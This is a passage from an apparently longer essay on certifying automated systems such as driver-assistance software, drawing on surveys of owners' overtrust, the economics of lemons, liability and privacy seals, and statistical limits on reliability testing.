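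If a machine explained its decisions, users could weigh its reasons, but a confident explanation of a bad decision could easily do harm. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) tested explanations in a simulated emergency where the robot pointed one way and a computer-animated crowd went another. Explanations made people more likely to follow the robot. This is useful if the robot is right, but it does not show that explanations improve people's judgement. To do that, they would also have to make people less likely to follow a robot that is wrong.

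Bainbridge also noted that for a person to follow a computer's reasoning in detail, the computer has to decide by methods, and at a speed, that the person can keep up with, even when these are not the most efficient. A car that waited for its passenger to approve its reasons before braking would be dangerous.

### What owners think their cars can do

Millions of people use driver-assistance systems, so users' understanding of automation can be tested outside the laboratory. Researchers from MIT and the market research firm J.D. Power gave 4,000 car owners a multiple-choice quiz on what automation can do (Streetsblog California, 2021). According to Streetsblog SF's *Most Drivers Don’t Know the Difference Between AVs and Driver Assistance Tech* (2021), 37% correctly understood what an autonomous car can and can't do, compared with 32% of Tesla owners. Respondents who said they knew "a great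 deal" about autonomous vehicles were less likely than others to do well.

A quiz like this partly tests vocabulary. Someone could wrongly call their car "self-driving" and still watch the road carefully. The result about self-declared experts is more worrying because it suggests that people's confidence is a poor guide to their knowledge.

In an early survey, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research body, named several systems and asked people what would be safe to do while using them. InsideEVs reported that 48% thought it safe to take their hands off the wheel with Tesla's "Autopilot", and 6% thought it safe to take a nap. Tesla told Digital Trends that the survey did not represent Tesla owners or people with experience of Autopilot. This was a fair objection, because people who have used a system might well know better.

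A later survey tested this. Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024), in *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, questioned about 600 people who regularly used one of three systems, none of which can replace the driver. The table shows their answers beside those from the survey about names.

| System | Does it allow hands-free driving? | People who thought hands-free driving safe, from the name | Regular users comfortable treating it as self-driving |
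|---|---|---|---|
| Super Cruise (General Motors) | Yes, under certain conditions | 27% | 53% |
| Autopilot (Tesla) | No | 48% | 42% |
| ProPILOT Assist (Nissan) | No | 33% | 12% |

People who judged the systems by name were most wary of Super Cruise, the only one that permits hands-free driving. Regular users had learned that Super Cruise could do more than the others, but about half of them overestimated what it could do. With about 200 users per system, chance could shift each figure by at most about seven percentage points, which is too little to explain the gap between Super Cruise and ProPILOT Assist.

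Tesla's objection therefore doesn't hold for Autopilot's users, though ProPILOT Assist's users suggest that experience need not produce overconfidence. It is hard to say why users of different systems differ. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) points to design and marketing, including television advertisements in which Super Cruise drivers patted their laps and clapped along to a song. But the systems' owners also differ in age and sex. Most Super Cruise owners were men and most were over 50, while a quarter of Autopilot owners were under 35.

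The users had received warnings, too. Many said they had needed to take over suddenly because the system did something unexpected, sometimes while they were doing something they shouldn't have been. Around 40% of the Super Cruise and Autopilot users said their system had at some point switched off and would not restart, which is how those systems respond to drivers who repeatedly ignore their warnings. Some of these drivers had probably confused this lockout with an ordinary pause, which would also show that they misunderstood the system.

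Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues surveyed 1,260 owners of Tesla, General Motors, Ford and Nissan cars between August 2023 and March 2024 to look for such misunderstandings. They showed each owner a video of a driver steering gently from one side of the lane to the other and asked what their own car's system would do. The system keeps helping to steer in Fords and Nissans but stops in Teslas and General Motors cars. Most owners in each of the four groups thought theirs would keep helping.

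Many owners whose systems require hands on the wheel also thought that they could drive hands-free for long periods. Some owners of hands-free systems wrongly thought that they couldn't. To take part, people first had to find three pieces of information on a picture of the dashboard, such as whether the car had detected a vehicle ahead. Mueller and colleagues turned away 1,491 people who failed and accepted the same number. Some of those rejected may never have used the systems, but if any had, excluding them made owners look better informed than they are.

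All these surveys rely on what people say, and a driver who is "comfortable treating" a car as self-driving may still glance up every few seconds. Each owner also answered only once, so the surveys cannot show whether an owner understands the system better after three years than after three weeks, or has merely stopped worrying about it.

Reuters' *Misuse of driver-assistance systems biggest risk to road safety, survey finds* (2026) reported that transport specialists considered misuse of driver assistance and distraction by in-car features bigger risks than mechanical faults. European regulators have also challenged the names of driver-assistance systems. IBTimes UK's *Tesla Renames FSD in Europe* (2026) reported in October that Tesla had renamed its Full Self-Driving software "Tesla Assisted Driving" across Europe, under pressure over whether the old name overstated its abilities. ETSC's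 *Q&A* (2026), from a road-safety group in Brussels, said on 1 December that EU member states might vote on the system's approval that month. The new name gives researchers a rare chance to compare owners of much the same software under two names.

### Distrust, and designs that help

People can also trust a good machine too little. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She also cites a 1980 study in which a computer aid worsened overall performance, because the operators still made all the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

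Drivers today show some of the same reluctance. Carscoops' *One In Five Drivers Switches Off The Safety Tech* (2026) reports that 20% of drivers disable safety features, though some may do so because of the beeping rather than because they doubt the features work. Distrust of self-driving software is clearer. CleanTechnica's *Tesla FSD Is Deeply Unpopular, Survey Shows* (2025) reported that 48% of consumers thought Tesla's Full Self-Driving should be illegal, and that it put off more than twice as many potential buyers as it attracted. Whether these people are too wary depends on how safe the software is, and most of them had no way to find that out.

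Distrust therefore supports the third step of the argument as much as overconfidence does. Someone who refuses a system that would have saved their life has misjudged it as badly as someone who falls asleep in one that needs watching. Distrust does change what certification might be for, since an independent finding could persuade nervous people to use a good system as well as restrain people who expect too much of a bad one. But a driver who hears that an authority has approved the car may watch the road even less, which would partly defeat the purpose of the approval if the system still needs a driver.

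The most encouraging results concern how the systems are designed. In their survey of 1,260 owners, Mueller and colleagues also showed videos of a car overtaking a pickup truck with a trailer. In one video the truck kept to the very edge of its lane, and in another it first swerved in and out of the lane several times. Owners of systems that let the driver share the steering were 40% less likely than other owners to say that they would keep their hands off the wheel with the steady truck, and 48% less likely with the swerving one, according to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024). There was no such difference on an empty road.

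This happened even though most owners in both groups gave the same answer about how their systems worked. Mueller suggests that drivers become reluctant to steer when steering switches the system off and they have to keep turning it back on. If so, drivers can pick up safer habits from how a car responds, without understanding how its system works. But the owners only said what they would do, and people who chose a Ford or a Nissan may have been more cautious to begin with.

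Many drivers also seem to know that they need help staying attentive, so they may be able to judge whether a system keeps them alert even if they cannot judge its decisions. In the survey of 600 regular users, the great majority of those who had received reminders to pay attention said the reminders were helpful, though some also found them annoying. After the researchers explained what lockouts were for, most respondents agreed that lockouts would make them feel safer. IIHS's *Consumers want safeguards with partial automation* found a similar preference among more than 1,000 drivers.

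An outside examiner can also check this. IIHS already rates the safeguards on partial automation, partly through track tests of how a system responds when the driver steers. Such a rating assesses the driver and the machine together, much as the IDA's proposed licence for particular pairings would.

Reminders and shared steering do not help a passenger in a driverless taxi, who has no wheel and can only decide whether to get in. The buyer of a connected door lock is in a similar position. The maze participants could see the robot stop in a corner with no exit, but a lock that a burglar could open from the street still works normally for its owner. A security label might help the buyer choose, provided that whoever awarded it had examined the lock properly.

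## Economics: hidden quality, liability and the worth of a certificate

If users can't tell a safe system from a dangerous one, makers have less reason to spend money on safety, because few customers will pay extra for something they can't see. Economists have studied markets like this since 1970. Much of their work supports the view that a maker's own assurance of safety is not enough, but they have also proposed making companies pay for the harm they cause, as an alternative to approval before sale.

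### Two makers of driving software

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) works out the problem for used cars ("lemon" is American slang for a bad one). Owners know how good their own cars are, but buyers know only the average. In Akerlof's example, quality ranges evenly from 0 to 2, an owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times that. At a price of 1, only owners of cars with a quality below 1 will sell. The average quality on sale is then 0.5, which is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so no buyer will pay 1. The same thing happens at every other price, so nobody trades, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

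Similar reasoning applies to makers who choose how much to spend on safety. Suppose Maker A spends $5,000 a car on its driving software and Maker B spends $1,000. Buyers who knew the difference would pay $7,000 for A's software and $2,000 for B's. They don't know, so if each maker sells half the cars, a sensible buyer will pay at most the average, $4,500, for either. A loses $500 on every car while B makes $3,500, so A must either leave the market or spend as little as B does. Once buyers realise that all the software is like B's, the price falls to $2,000. Nobody sells the better software any more, even though buyers who could recognise it would have paid $2,000 a car more than A spent on it.

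If safe software made up more than 60% of the market, the average price would cover A's costs. Even then, A would usually earn more by cutting its spending, because its own quality would barely affect the price in a market with many makers. As Akerlof puts it, the returns for good quality go mainly to the whole group of sellers.

With a certificate that buyers believed, A could charge up to $7,000 and make $2,000 a car, compared with $1,000 if it copied B, so it would pay up to $1,000 a car to be certified. B would pay up to $5,000 a car if it could get the same certificate without improving its software, because its profit would rise from $1,000 a car to $6,000. The certificate therefore helps buyers only if B can't get it without improving its software.

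Akerlof assumes that sellers know the quality of what they sell, which is only partly true of driving software. A maker knows how much testing it did and what went wrong, but it may not know how often its product will fail in rare situations. Akerlof shows that trade can continue when buyers and sellers are equally uncertain. To the extent that nobody knows the failure rate, people may buy dangerous software without anyone having deceived them. An examiner would then have to discover the danger, which is harder than making the maker reveal it.

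### What buyers can learn from using a product

Economists sort products by when buyers can judge their quality. Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods from experience goods in 1970 (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011, *The Economics of Credence Goods*). Buyers can judge search goods, such as clothes, by inspecting them before they pay, but they have to use experience goods, such as wine, to judge them. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality buyers may be unable to judge even after use. For example, a car owner may never learn whether the part a mechanic replaced was faulty.

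A self-driving car has qualities of all three kinds. A buyer can inspect the size of the boot and will soon notice whether the car brakes smoothly. But an owner who takes 500 trips a year will probably go a year without a dangerous mistake even if the system makes one in every 1,000 trips, so the rate of such mistakes is close to a credence quality. Makers therefore have a much stronger commercial reason to perfect the braking, which customers feel every day, than to prevent the rare dangerous mistake.

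Dulleck and colleagues tested what protects buyers of credence goods in an experiment with 936 people trading as sellers and customers. Each customer needed either a cheap or an expensive service, and only the seller could find out which. The researchers tested all 16 combinations of four conditions: whether sellers had to meet the customer's need (which they called liability), whether sellers had to charge for the service they actually provided, whether customers could recognise sellers from earlier rounds, and whether customers could choose between sellers. Liability made by far the most difference, while reputation had little influence. Competition lowered prices, but without liability sellers still often provided too little.

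No customer in the experiment could sue, so this result isn't evidence for lawsuits over certification. The researchers removed the seller's option of providing too little, and a perfectly enforced safety standard would do the same. The result about reputation bears more directly on driving software. A maker's reputation can't do much for customers who don't know when the maker has provided too little. By contrast, in earlier experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran, which Dulleck and colleagues discuss, reputation and competition improved results for experience goods, whose quality customers learn after buying them.

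A car can injure pedestrians and cyclists, who have no part in its sale. Suppose A's extra spending also spares them harm worth $1,500 per car sold. A buyer who knew this would still have no selfish reason to pay for it, so the market would provide too little safety even if every buyer were an expert. A voluntary seal would not solve this, because pedestrians don't choose which cars drive past them. They need either a standard that every maker must meet or a right to compensation.

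### Making companies pay for harm

A right to compensation might be enough without certification. If a company had to pay for all the harm its software did, every dangerous mistake would cost it money, even if buyers couldn't have foreseen it. The company usually knows its product best, so it could spend its safety budget where it would do the most good. Regulators wouldn't have to predict how the software might fail, and nobody would have to wait for certification before using a product that could save lives. Insurers could charge careless makers more, crashes would drive customers away, and pedestrians as well as passengers could sue.

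Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, put this case in mathematical form. A company spends *x* on care, which leaves a probability *p*(*x*) of an accident that does harm *h*. The best level of care for society is the one that minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*.

A company that can lose no more than its assets *y*, and that victims will sue with probability *q*, instead minimises

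*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*).

If victims always sue and the company can pay in full, the company pays for all the harm it causes, so it takes the right amount of care without a regulator. A regulator who can't observe how much harm each company might do has to set one standard for all of them. This makes the least dangerous companies spend too much on safety and lets the most dangerous spend too little.

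Suppose an extra round of software checks costs $300,000 and would cut the chance of a $100 million accident from 2% to 1%. The checks prevent an expected $1 million of harm, so a company that would have to pay for all the harm will carry them out. A company with assets of only $20 million can't lose more than that, so the checks would save it an expected $200,000 and it will skip them. A rich company that expects victims to sue only one time in four will also skip them, because it would save an expected $250,000.

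In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) names four considerations that determine whether liability or regulation is better: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it would be sued, and what each approach costs to run.

Makers of driving software know more than any authority about their own code, sensors and near misses, which favours liability over regulation. But an authority that collects reports from every maker can learn of hazards one company has overlooked. The federal committee, for example, warned about driverless cars and dead traffic lights, a danger Waymo had not fully prepared for. Shavell extended the 1983 model to cover such cases and found that regulation can correct companies that underestimate a risk common to all of them.

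A large technology company can compensate the victims of one crash, but a start-up may not be able to, and a fault that appears in thousands of cars on the same day could ruin a much bigger firm. A company with few assets may also choose not to insure itself. In *The judgment proof problem* (1986), Shavell gives the example of someone with assets of $30,000 who could cause $100,000 of harm. Seventy percent of the premium for full cover would pay for losses that this person would not have to bear without insurance.

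A legislature could make insurance compulsory. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that this tends to make companies more careful if insurers can observe their level of care, and less careful if insurers can't. An insurer that charges every maker the same premium gives none of them a reason to improve. To charge a dangerous maker more before its first serious crash, the insurer would have to examine the software or hire someone to do it. Compulsory insurance might therefore lead to something close to certification, with insurers as the examiners.

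The chance of a lawsuit depends on the kind of harm. A person hit by a driverless car usually knows what hit them, so liability should work fairly well for crashes, though the victim may need data that only the company holds. It works less well for security, where the obvious culprit is the burglar rather than the company that made the lock. Liability is weakest for privacy, because people whose data has leaked may never find out, and each may have lost too little to justify suing.

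Liability usually costs less to administer than certification, because courts deal only with products that have hurt someone, while examiners have to check every product. The difference is smaller for software, since one examination can cover thousands of identical cars, but frequent updates increase it again by requiring new examinations.

For crashes, then, the considerations favour using both liability and regulation, which is also the usual result in Shavell's 1983 model. If liability is only somewhat weakened, the best arrangement combines it with a standard lower than regulation alone would require. The standard forces everyone to take some care, and the threat of lawsuits pushes the more dangerous companies to do more. Regulation alone is just as good only when companies are very unlikely to pay, as may be true of many privacy harms. American law already allows both. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci,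 in *Soft Regulators, Tough Judges*, quote the federal statute on vehicle safety, under which a company that complies with a standard can still be liable for harm.

Shavell's model supports a modest safety standard, but it assumes that companies meet the standard, so it doesn't show that an independent body must certify each product. In practice somebody has to check whether they do, and buyers and courts gain nothing from a check that dangerous products pass as easily as safe ones.

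### How accurate seals and labels have been

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested whether websites with a privacy seal deserved more trust than those without one. Edelman, an economist at Harvard Business School, compared the member lists of two American certifiers, TRUSTe and BBBOnLine, with safety ratings for about half a million of the most popular websites. The ratings came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose automated programs signed up to sites with single-use email addresses to measure the resulting junk mail. The programs also installed any software the sites offered and scanned it for spyware.

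| Certifier | Certified sites | Untrustworthy among them | Untrustworthy among other sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 50 (5.4%) | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine | 287 | 3 (1.0%) | 2.5% |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Edelman uses Bayes' rule to show that a seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones. About 0.17% of trustworthy sites held TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones, so a visitor with no other information should have trusted a site slightly less on seeing it. The result held when Edelman allowed for a site's popularity, and among sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which had more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

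Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, and its ratings did not measure what TRUSTe had promised. TRUSTe's rules allowed a site to send hundreds of emails a week or bundle advertising software with its downloads, as long as it met requirements such as disclosing how it used people's information. A site could therefore follow the rules and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests, though visitors probably took the seal to mean more than compliance with those rules.

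TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. These figures show that TRUSTe did some checking, but not that the sites that passed were better than those that never applied.

BBBOnLine, run by the Better Business Bureau, did better. It required applicants to join a local branch of the Bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and follow about three dozen rules on privacy policies and site practices. People in the industry told Edelman that these detailed evaluations explained its success, whereas TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments. The evidence is encouraging but thin. Three of the 287 sites with the seal were untrustworthy. If the seal had meant nothing, about seven would be expected, and chance alone would produce three or fewer about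 7% of the time. Among sites with downloads or sign-up forms, the estimated link between the seal and trustworthiness was negative, though chance could explain that too. The evaluations were also slow. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applicants and reported only 631 certificates, and it later closed the privacy programme to new applicants.

Privacy labels in app stores show that companies' claims about their own software can be inaccurate when nobody outside the company checks them. Apple has required labels since December 2020 and Google since 2022, and developers fill them in themselves. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Lalaine*, ran 5,102 iPhone apps and found that the labels of 3,423 of them, or 67%, did not match what the apps did. They had picked many apps that already looked suspicious, so the rate for all apps is probably lower. *Data Safety vs. App Privacy* (2023) cites another study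 that examined the data sent by 1,687 iPhone apps and found that 16% sent data they had not declared.

Arkalakis, Diamantaris and colleagues (2024) ran almost 5,000 Android apps for *Abandon All Hope Ye Who Enter Here* and found at least one discrepancy in 81%. They counted any sensitive data that an app read without declaring it, even though Google's rules exempt data that never leaves the phone. The figure for apps that shared undeclared data was 43%.

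The highest estimate is the least informative. Khatun and Bello (2026), in *Disclosure Divergence*, found at least one inconsistency between label and privacy policy in over 90% of 6,051 Android apps. They used a language model to read the policies and made 28 comparisons for each app. If the model got even 5% of these wrong, about three-quarters of consistent apps would appear to have an inconsistency. The method also misses cases where the label and policy agree but are both false.

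Silva, Denipitiyage and colleagues (2026), in *PrivPRISM*, compared the privacy policies and labels of popular Android games with the games' code. The long policies, which few people read, disclosed 67% of the code's possible uses of sensitive data, while the short labels meant for customers disclosed only 36%. Some of that code may never run.

Some developers are surely hiding things, but many are confused. Khedkar, Soliman and Schlichtig (2026), in *Challenges in Android Data Disclosure*, surveyed 41 developers and found that more than a third did not sort their app's data into Google's categories. They also studied online discussions among 642 others, who struggled to understand the form and worried that Google would reject their apps. Developers often build apps from other companies' components and may not know what data those collect. Xiao and colleagues examined 18 guides from such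 companies on how to fill in Apple's label and found that 14 were wrong, incomplete or vague.

A company's declaration can therefore be unreliable even if the company is honest. This matters for all self-certification, including by American carmakers, although they have larger legal departments and more to lose than most app developers.

### Why certifiers let bad products through

The example of Makers A and B shows why a weak certificate attracts the wrong applicants. B, the careless maker, gains $5,000 a car from an undeserved seal, while A, the careful one, gains only $1,000. If anyone can get the seal by filling in a form and paying a fee, B will be at least as keen to apply as A, a problem economists call adverse selection. To prevent it, the certifier has to set an examination that B can't pass without spending nearly as much on safety as A does.

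A certifier may have little reason to set a demanding standard. TRUSTe charged sites up to $7,999 a year, and it would have earned nothing from a site it turned away. At first it required only that a site have some kind of privacy policy. Some of its requirements repeated existing law, such as the rule that people must be able to unsubscribe from emails. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a member to change anything. According to a source that Edelman cites, it revoked two certificates in ten years. In 2004 it cleared the company Gratis Internet after users complained. New York's attorney general later found that Gratis had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users despite promising not to.

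Edelman suggests that people learn slowly, so visitors can keep trusting such a seal, and companies can keep paying for it, for years because of the reputation of the certifier's first members. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later ratings, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006. This comparison fits the explanation, although it relies on the assumption that sites had not changed before they were rated. People would probably learn even more slowly about driving software, since they would have to notice a difference in the rate of rare crashes.

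Compulsory approval prevents careless makers from being over-represented among applicants, because every maker has to pass before it can sell anything. But the standard may still be too low, and examiners may still depend on the companies they examine, as when American aviation authorities delegated checks on Boeing's aircraft to Boeing.

Edelman proposes that regulators could oversee certifiers, publish the complaints about certified sites, or make certifiers liable for negligent mistakes. Akerlof had suggested guarantees as one answer to hidden quality, but TRUSTe's terms forbade visitors to rely on its certificates. The evidence for Edelman's remedies is weak. Edelman compares publishing complaints to the US government's tables of airline complaints, but does not show that the tables improved airlines. Edelman also says attempts to hold auditors and credit-rating agencies liable have had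 mixed results.

Arkalakis and colleagues recommend automatic checks of app labels, and their study shows that a program can find undeclared data in thousands of apps. Enforcement also matters. Khedkar and colleagues report that Google removed more than 1.3 million apps in 2024 for collecting too much data. Yet the sample Khatun and Bello gathered in August and September 2025 still included labels that contradicted the developers' privacy policies.

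Liability for certifiers has the same weakness as liability for makers. A small testing firm that wrongly approves the software in 100,000 cars could cause far more harm than it could pay for. The threat of a lawsuit would do little to make it more careful, unless it had to carry insurance from an insurer able to judge the quality of its tests.

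## Statistics: how much testing would show that a system is safe enough

Insurers, courts and certifiers need a way to find out how safe a system is. Running it for a long time and counting the failures works well for faults that appear every few days. The failures that kill people are usually very rare, so measuring their rate this way would require far more testing.

### The basic calculation

Suppose a system fails on average *r* times an hour, and failures strike at random, so that no hour is riskier than another. The chance that it runs for *t* hours without failing is

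e^(−*rt*).

A tester who sees no failures may just have been lucky. If a system fails at a constant rate of *r* per hour, the chance that it runs for *t* hours without failing is e^(−*rt*). This chance falls to 5% when *rt* is about 3, so a test must run for about 3/*r* hours without a failure to give 95% confidence that the rate is below *r*. For example, to show with this confidence that a door lock jams less than once in 1,000 days, a tester needs 3,000 days without a jam, or 100 days with 30 locks. If one lock jams during the test, the total needed rises to about 4,700 days.

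Here, "95% confidence" means that a lock that jams at least once every 1,000 days on average would have had at least a 95% chance of jamming during the test. This is different from a 95% chance that the lock is good, which also depends on how likely the lock was to be good before the test.

Software can have a failure rate even though it doesn't wear out. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, explain that the randomness comes from outside the program. The program encounters an unpredictable series of situations, and occasionally one of them triggers a fault that was there from the start.

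### Aircraft and cars

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered flight software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. At that limit, the software would fail on average once in ten billion hours, so one copy would have to run for more than a million years before a tester could expect to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running side by side, it would take 114 years. By the 3/*r* rule, showing with 95% confidence that the software meets the limit would take three times as long, even if no copy failed.

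The requirement is not excessive. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considers a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over a 30-year life. If a given critical system fails on average once in a billion hours, the fleet still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in that time, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

Cars are allowed to be much more dangerous than aircraft, so showing that they are safe enough should take less testing. In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive without a death to show that they were no worse. Dividing 3 by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles gives about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at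 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes far more driving. Suppose they cause 20% fewer deaths per mile. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the driverless cars about 43. A count of 43 rare events typically varies by six or seven in either direction (the square root of 43), so a gap of 11 is only just large enough to rule out luck with 95% confidence. The cars would still have only about a 50% chance of passing this test, because their count is about as likely to come out above 43 as below it. Kalra and Paddock found that an 80% chance would take 11 billion miles. Halving the improvement roughly quadruples the distance, and cars that were 5% safer would need 215 billion miles.

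Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so they need far less driving:

| What the test has to show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries | Miles needed for reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, if none occur in the test | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The cars' own rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
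| Rate lower than for human drivers, if it is really 20% lower (80% chance of passing) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Fleets have grown since 2016. A company with 3,000 taxis that each drive 250 miles a day would cover about 275 million miles in a year, and Waymo's cars have by now driven distances of this order without a human driver. But such taxis carry passengers and share the road with everyone else, so this evidence comes too late to help an authority decide whether to let them start. Crashes can be used as a stand-in for deaths only if the two rise and fall together, and a car that never has a minor collision could still, very occasionally, fail to detect a pedestrian while driving at full speed.

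The comparison with people in the table is also unsettled, because the human death rate changes over time. The American rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because cars improved, so a driverless car that matches today's drivers may not match drivers in ten years.

None of this shows that driverless cars are dangerous, because the same statistical problem arises whether the cars would save thousands of lives or take them. Kalra and Paddock warn that waiting for statistical certainty could needlessly prolong the harm that human drivers do. They recommend pilot schemes and rules designed to change as evidence comes in.

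### Why fixing faults does not shorten the test enough

Engineers normally fix the faults that testing reveals, so a program should improve as they test it. A reliability growth model fits a curve to the times between failures and predicts how reliable the program will be after the latest fix. If engineers could trust the curve far enough ahead, they would not need to test the finished program for billions of hours.

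Reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. Littlewood and Strigini give figures from the testing of a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to be found early. Those that remain are harder to find, and each contributes less to the failure rate. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

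Butler and Finelli extrapolated failure data from six programs to the one-in-a-billion requirement, generously assuming that the trend would hold. Finding just the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years of testing, depending on the program. A fix can also introduce a worse fault, and the only direct way to rule this out is another long test.

Growth models are still useful for more modest purposes. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) fitted them to 51 months of data on Waymo's disengagements, the occasions when control passed from the software to a human test driver. They concluded that the forecasts could help a company plan its testing, but warned against reading fewer disengagements as greater safety. As the car improves, its test driver may become complacent and fail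 to step in when needed. A company judged on disengagements also has an incentive to reduce them whether or not the car gets safer.

### Why separately written versions fail together

Aircraft designers protect against broken hardware by installing several copies of a part. Copies of a program would all contain the same faults, so some engineers have several teams write different programs to the same specification and use the majority output. Suppose each of three programs gets one input in a million wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong on the same input is about three in a trillion (3 × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶). Engineers would then need only a feasible amount of testing to establish each program's error rate, and could calculate the much lower rate for the combined system.

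John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that versions fail independently by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. Butler and Finelli report that the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason is that programmers make similar errors. Another is that some inputs are harder than others, so if one program gets an input wrong, the others are more likely to get it wrong too, even if the programmers worked separately.

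Separate versions make a system more reliable, but nobody can say by how much without measuring how often they fail together, which brings back the original problem. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in ten million hours. Joint failures are then hundreds of times as frequent as they would be if the versions failed independently, but a 100-year test would have about a 92% chance of showing none.

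### Littlewood and Strigini's conclusion

Littlewood and Strigini also considered whether a maker's record could supply the evidence that testing cannot. If ten products built by the same method have all met their reliability target, and an assessor has nothing else to go on, the probability that the eleventh will do so is 11/12, or about 92%. This matters for Smith's proposal to judge the company rather than the car, because a good record justifies some trust but cannot by itself support a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

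They examined growth models, failure-free testing, separate versions, good engineering practice and proof, and found that each could only confirm reliability well below the strictest requirements. Combining them helped only slightly. They concluded that nobody yet had a way to confirm such extreme reliability in a system that depends on complex software. Some complex systems have turned out to be extremely reliable, but engineers who built one would not know that they had succeeded until people had used it for a very long time.

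Littlewood and Strigini saw two ways to respond. An authority can judge the software on other grounds, as aviation authorities did when they accepted evidence of good development practice in place of a measured failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini thought this evidence gave far less assurance than was needed. Designers can also make the system depend less on the software. For instance, British guidelines for nuclear power did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed more protection had to have separate safety mechanisms as well.

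In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back after almost twenty years and found their basic message still valid. They objected to readers who thought they had set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. Some requirements had meanwhile become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was supposed to fail no more than once in a billion demands, compared with once in ten million for an earlier one. They were also disappointed that hardly anyone had recorded how well the recommended methods worked, such as how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

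### Starting with evidence from before the road test

The 3/*r* rule ignores everything the tester knew before the test. This seems wasteful if, for example, engineers have simulated the car extensively or mathematically proved that part of its software is correct. Bayesian inference lets an assessor start with a degree of belief and update it as the miles accumulate. But the assessor normally has to assign a probability to every possible failure rate. Nobody can justify such a detailed set of beliefs, and when a test shows few or no failures, those details can determine the result.

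Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only one or two beliefs that the evidence can support. The method then gives the least favourable result across all sets of probabilities consistent with those beliefs.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply this to RAND's example. Their assessor is 90% confident, before any road test, that a car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver, and wants to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as one. The calculation runs as follows:

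1. The assessor has said nothing about the other 10%, so the method assumes the worst. It supposes that, if the car misses its target, its death rate is only just above the human rate, because testing would take longest to expose such a car.
2. The odds in the car's favour are therefore 9 to 1. Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the test has to multiply the odds by 19/9, or about 2.1.
3. After *n* miles without a death, the odds have grown by a factor of about e^((*p* − *ε*)*n*), where *p* is the human death rate per mile and *ε* is one hundredth of it.
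4. This factor reaches 2.1 after about 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure.

An assessor who began with only 10% confidence would need to multiply the odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles.

The reduction in testing is smaller than it looks, because 69 million miles only raise the assessor's confidence from 90% to 95%. Most of the final confidence comes from the initial belief. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this belief could rest on a simple safety subsystem that uses no machine learning and can bring the car to a safe stop, since engineers can verify such a system by established methods. To turn that verification into a figure like 90%, an assessor would ideally know what share of similarly verified systems were free of dangerous faults, but Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was keeping such records.

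The method also assumes that every mile is equally risky and independent of the others. And an assessor who starts out confident can need far more miles if people die during the test. With 43 deaths, the assessor who began with 90% confidence would need about 79 billion miles to claim a death rate 20% below the human one. A standard Bayesian calculation that began by treating all failure rates as equally likely would need 6.4 billion.

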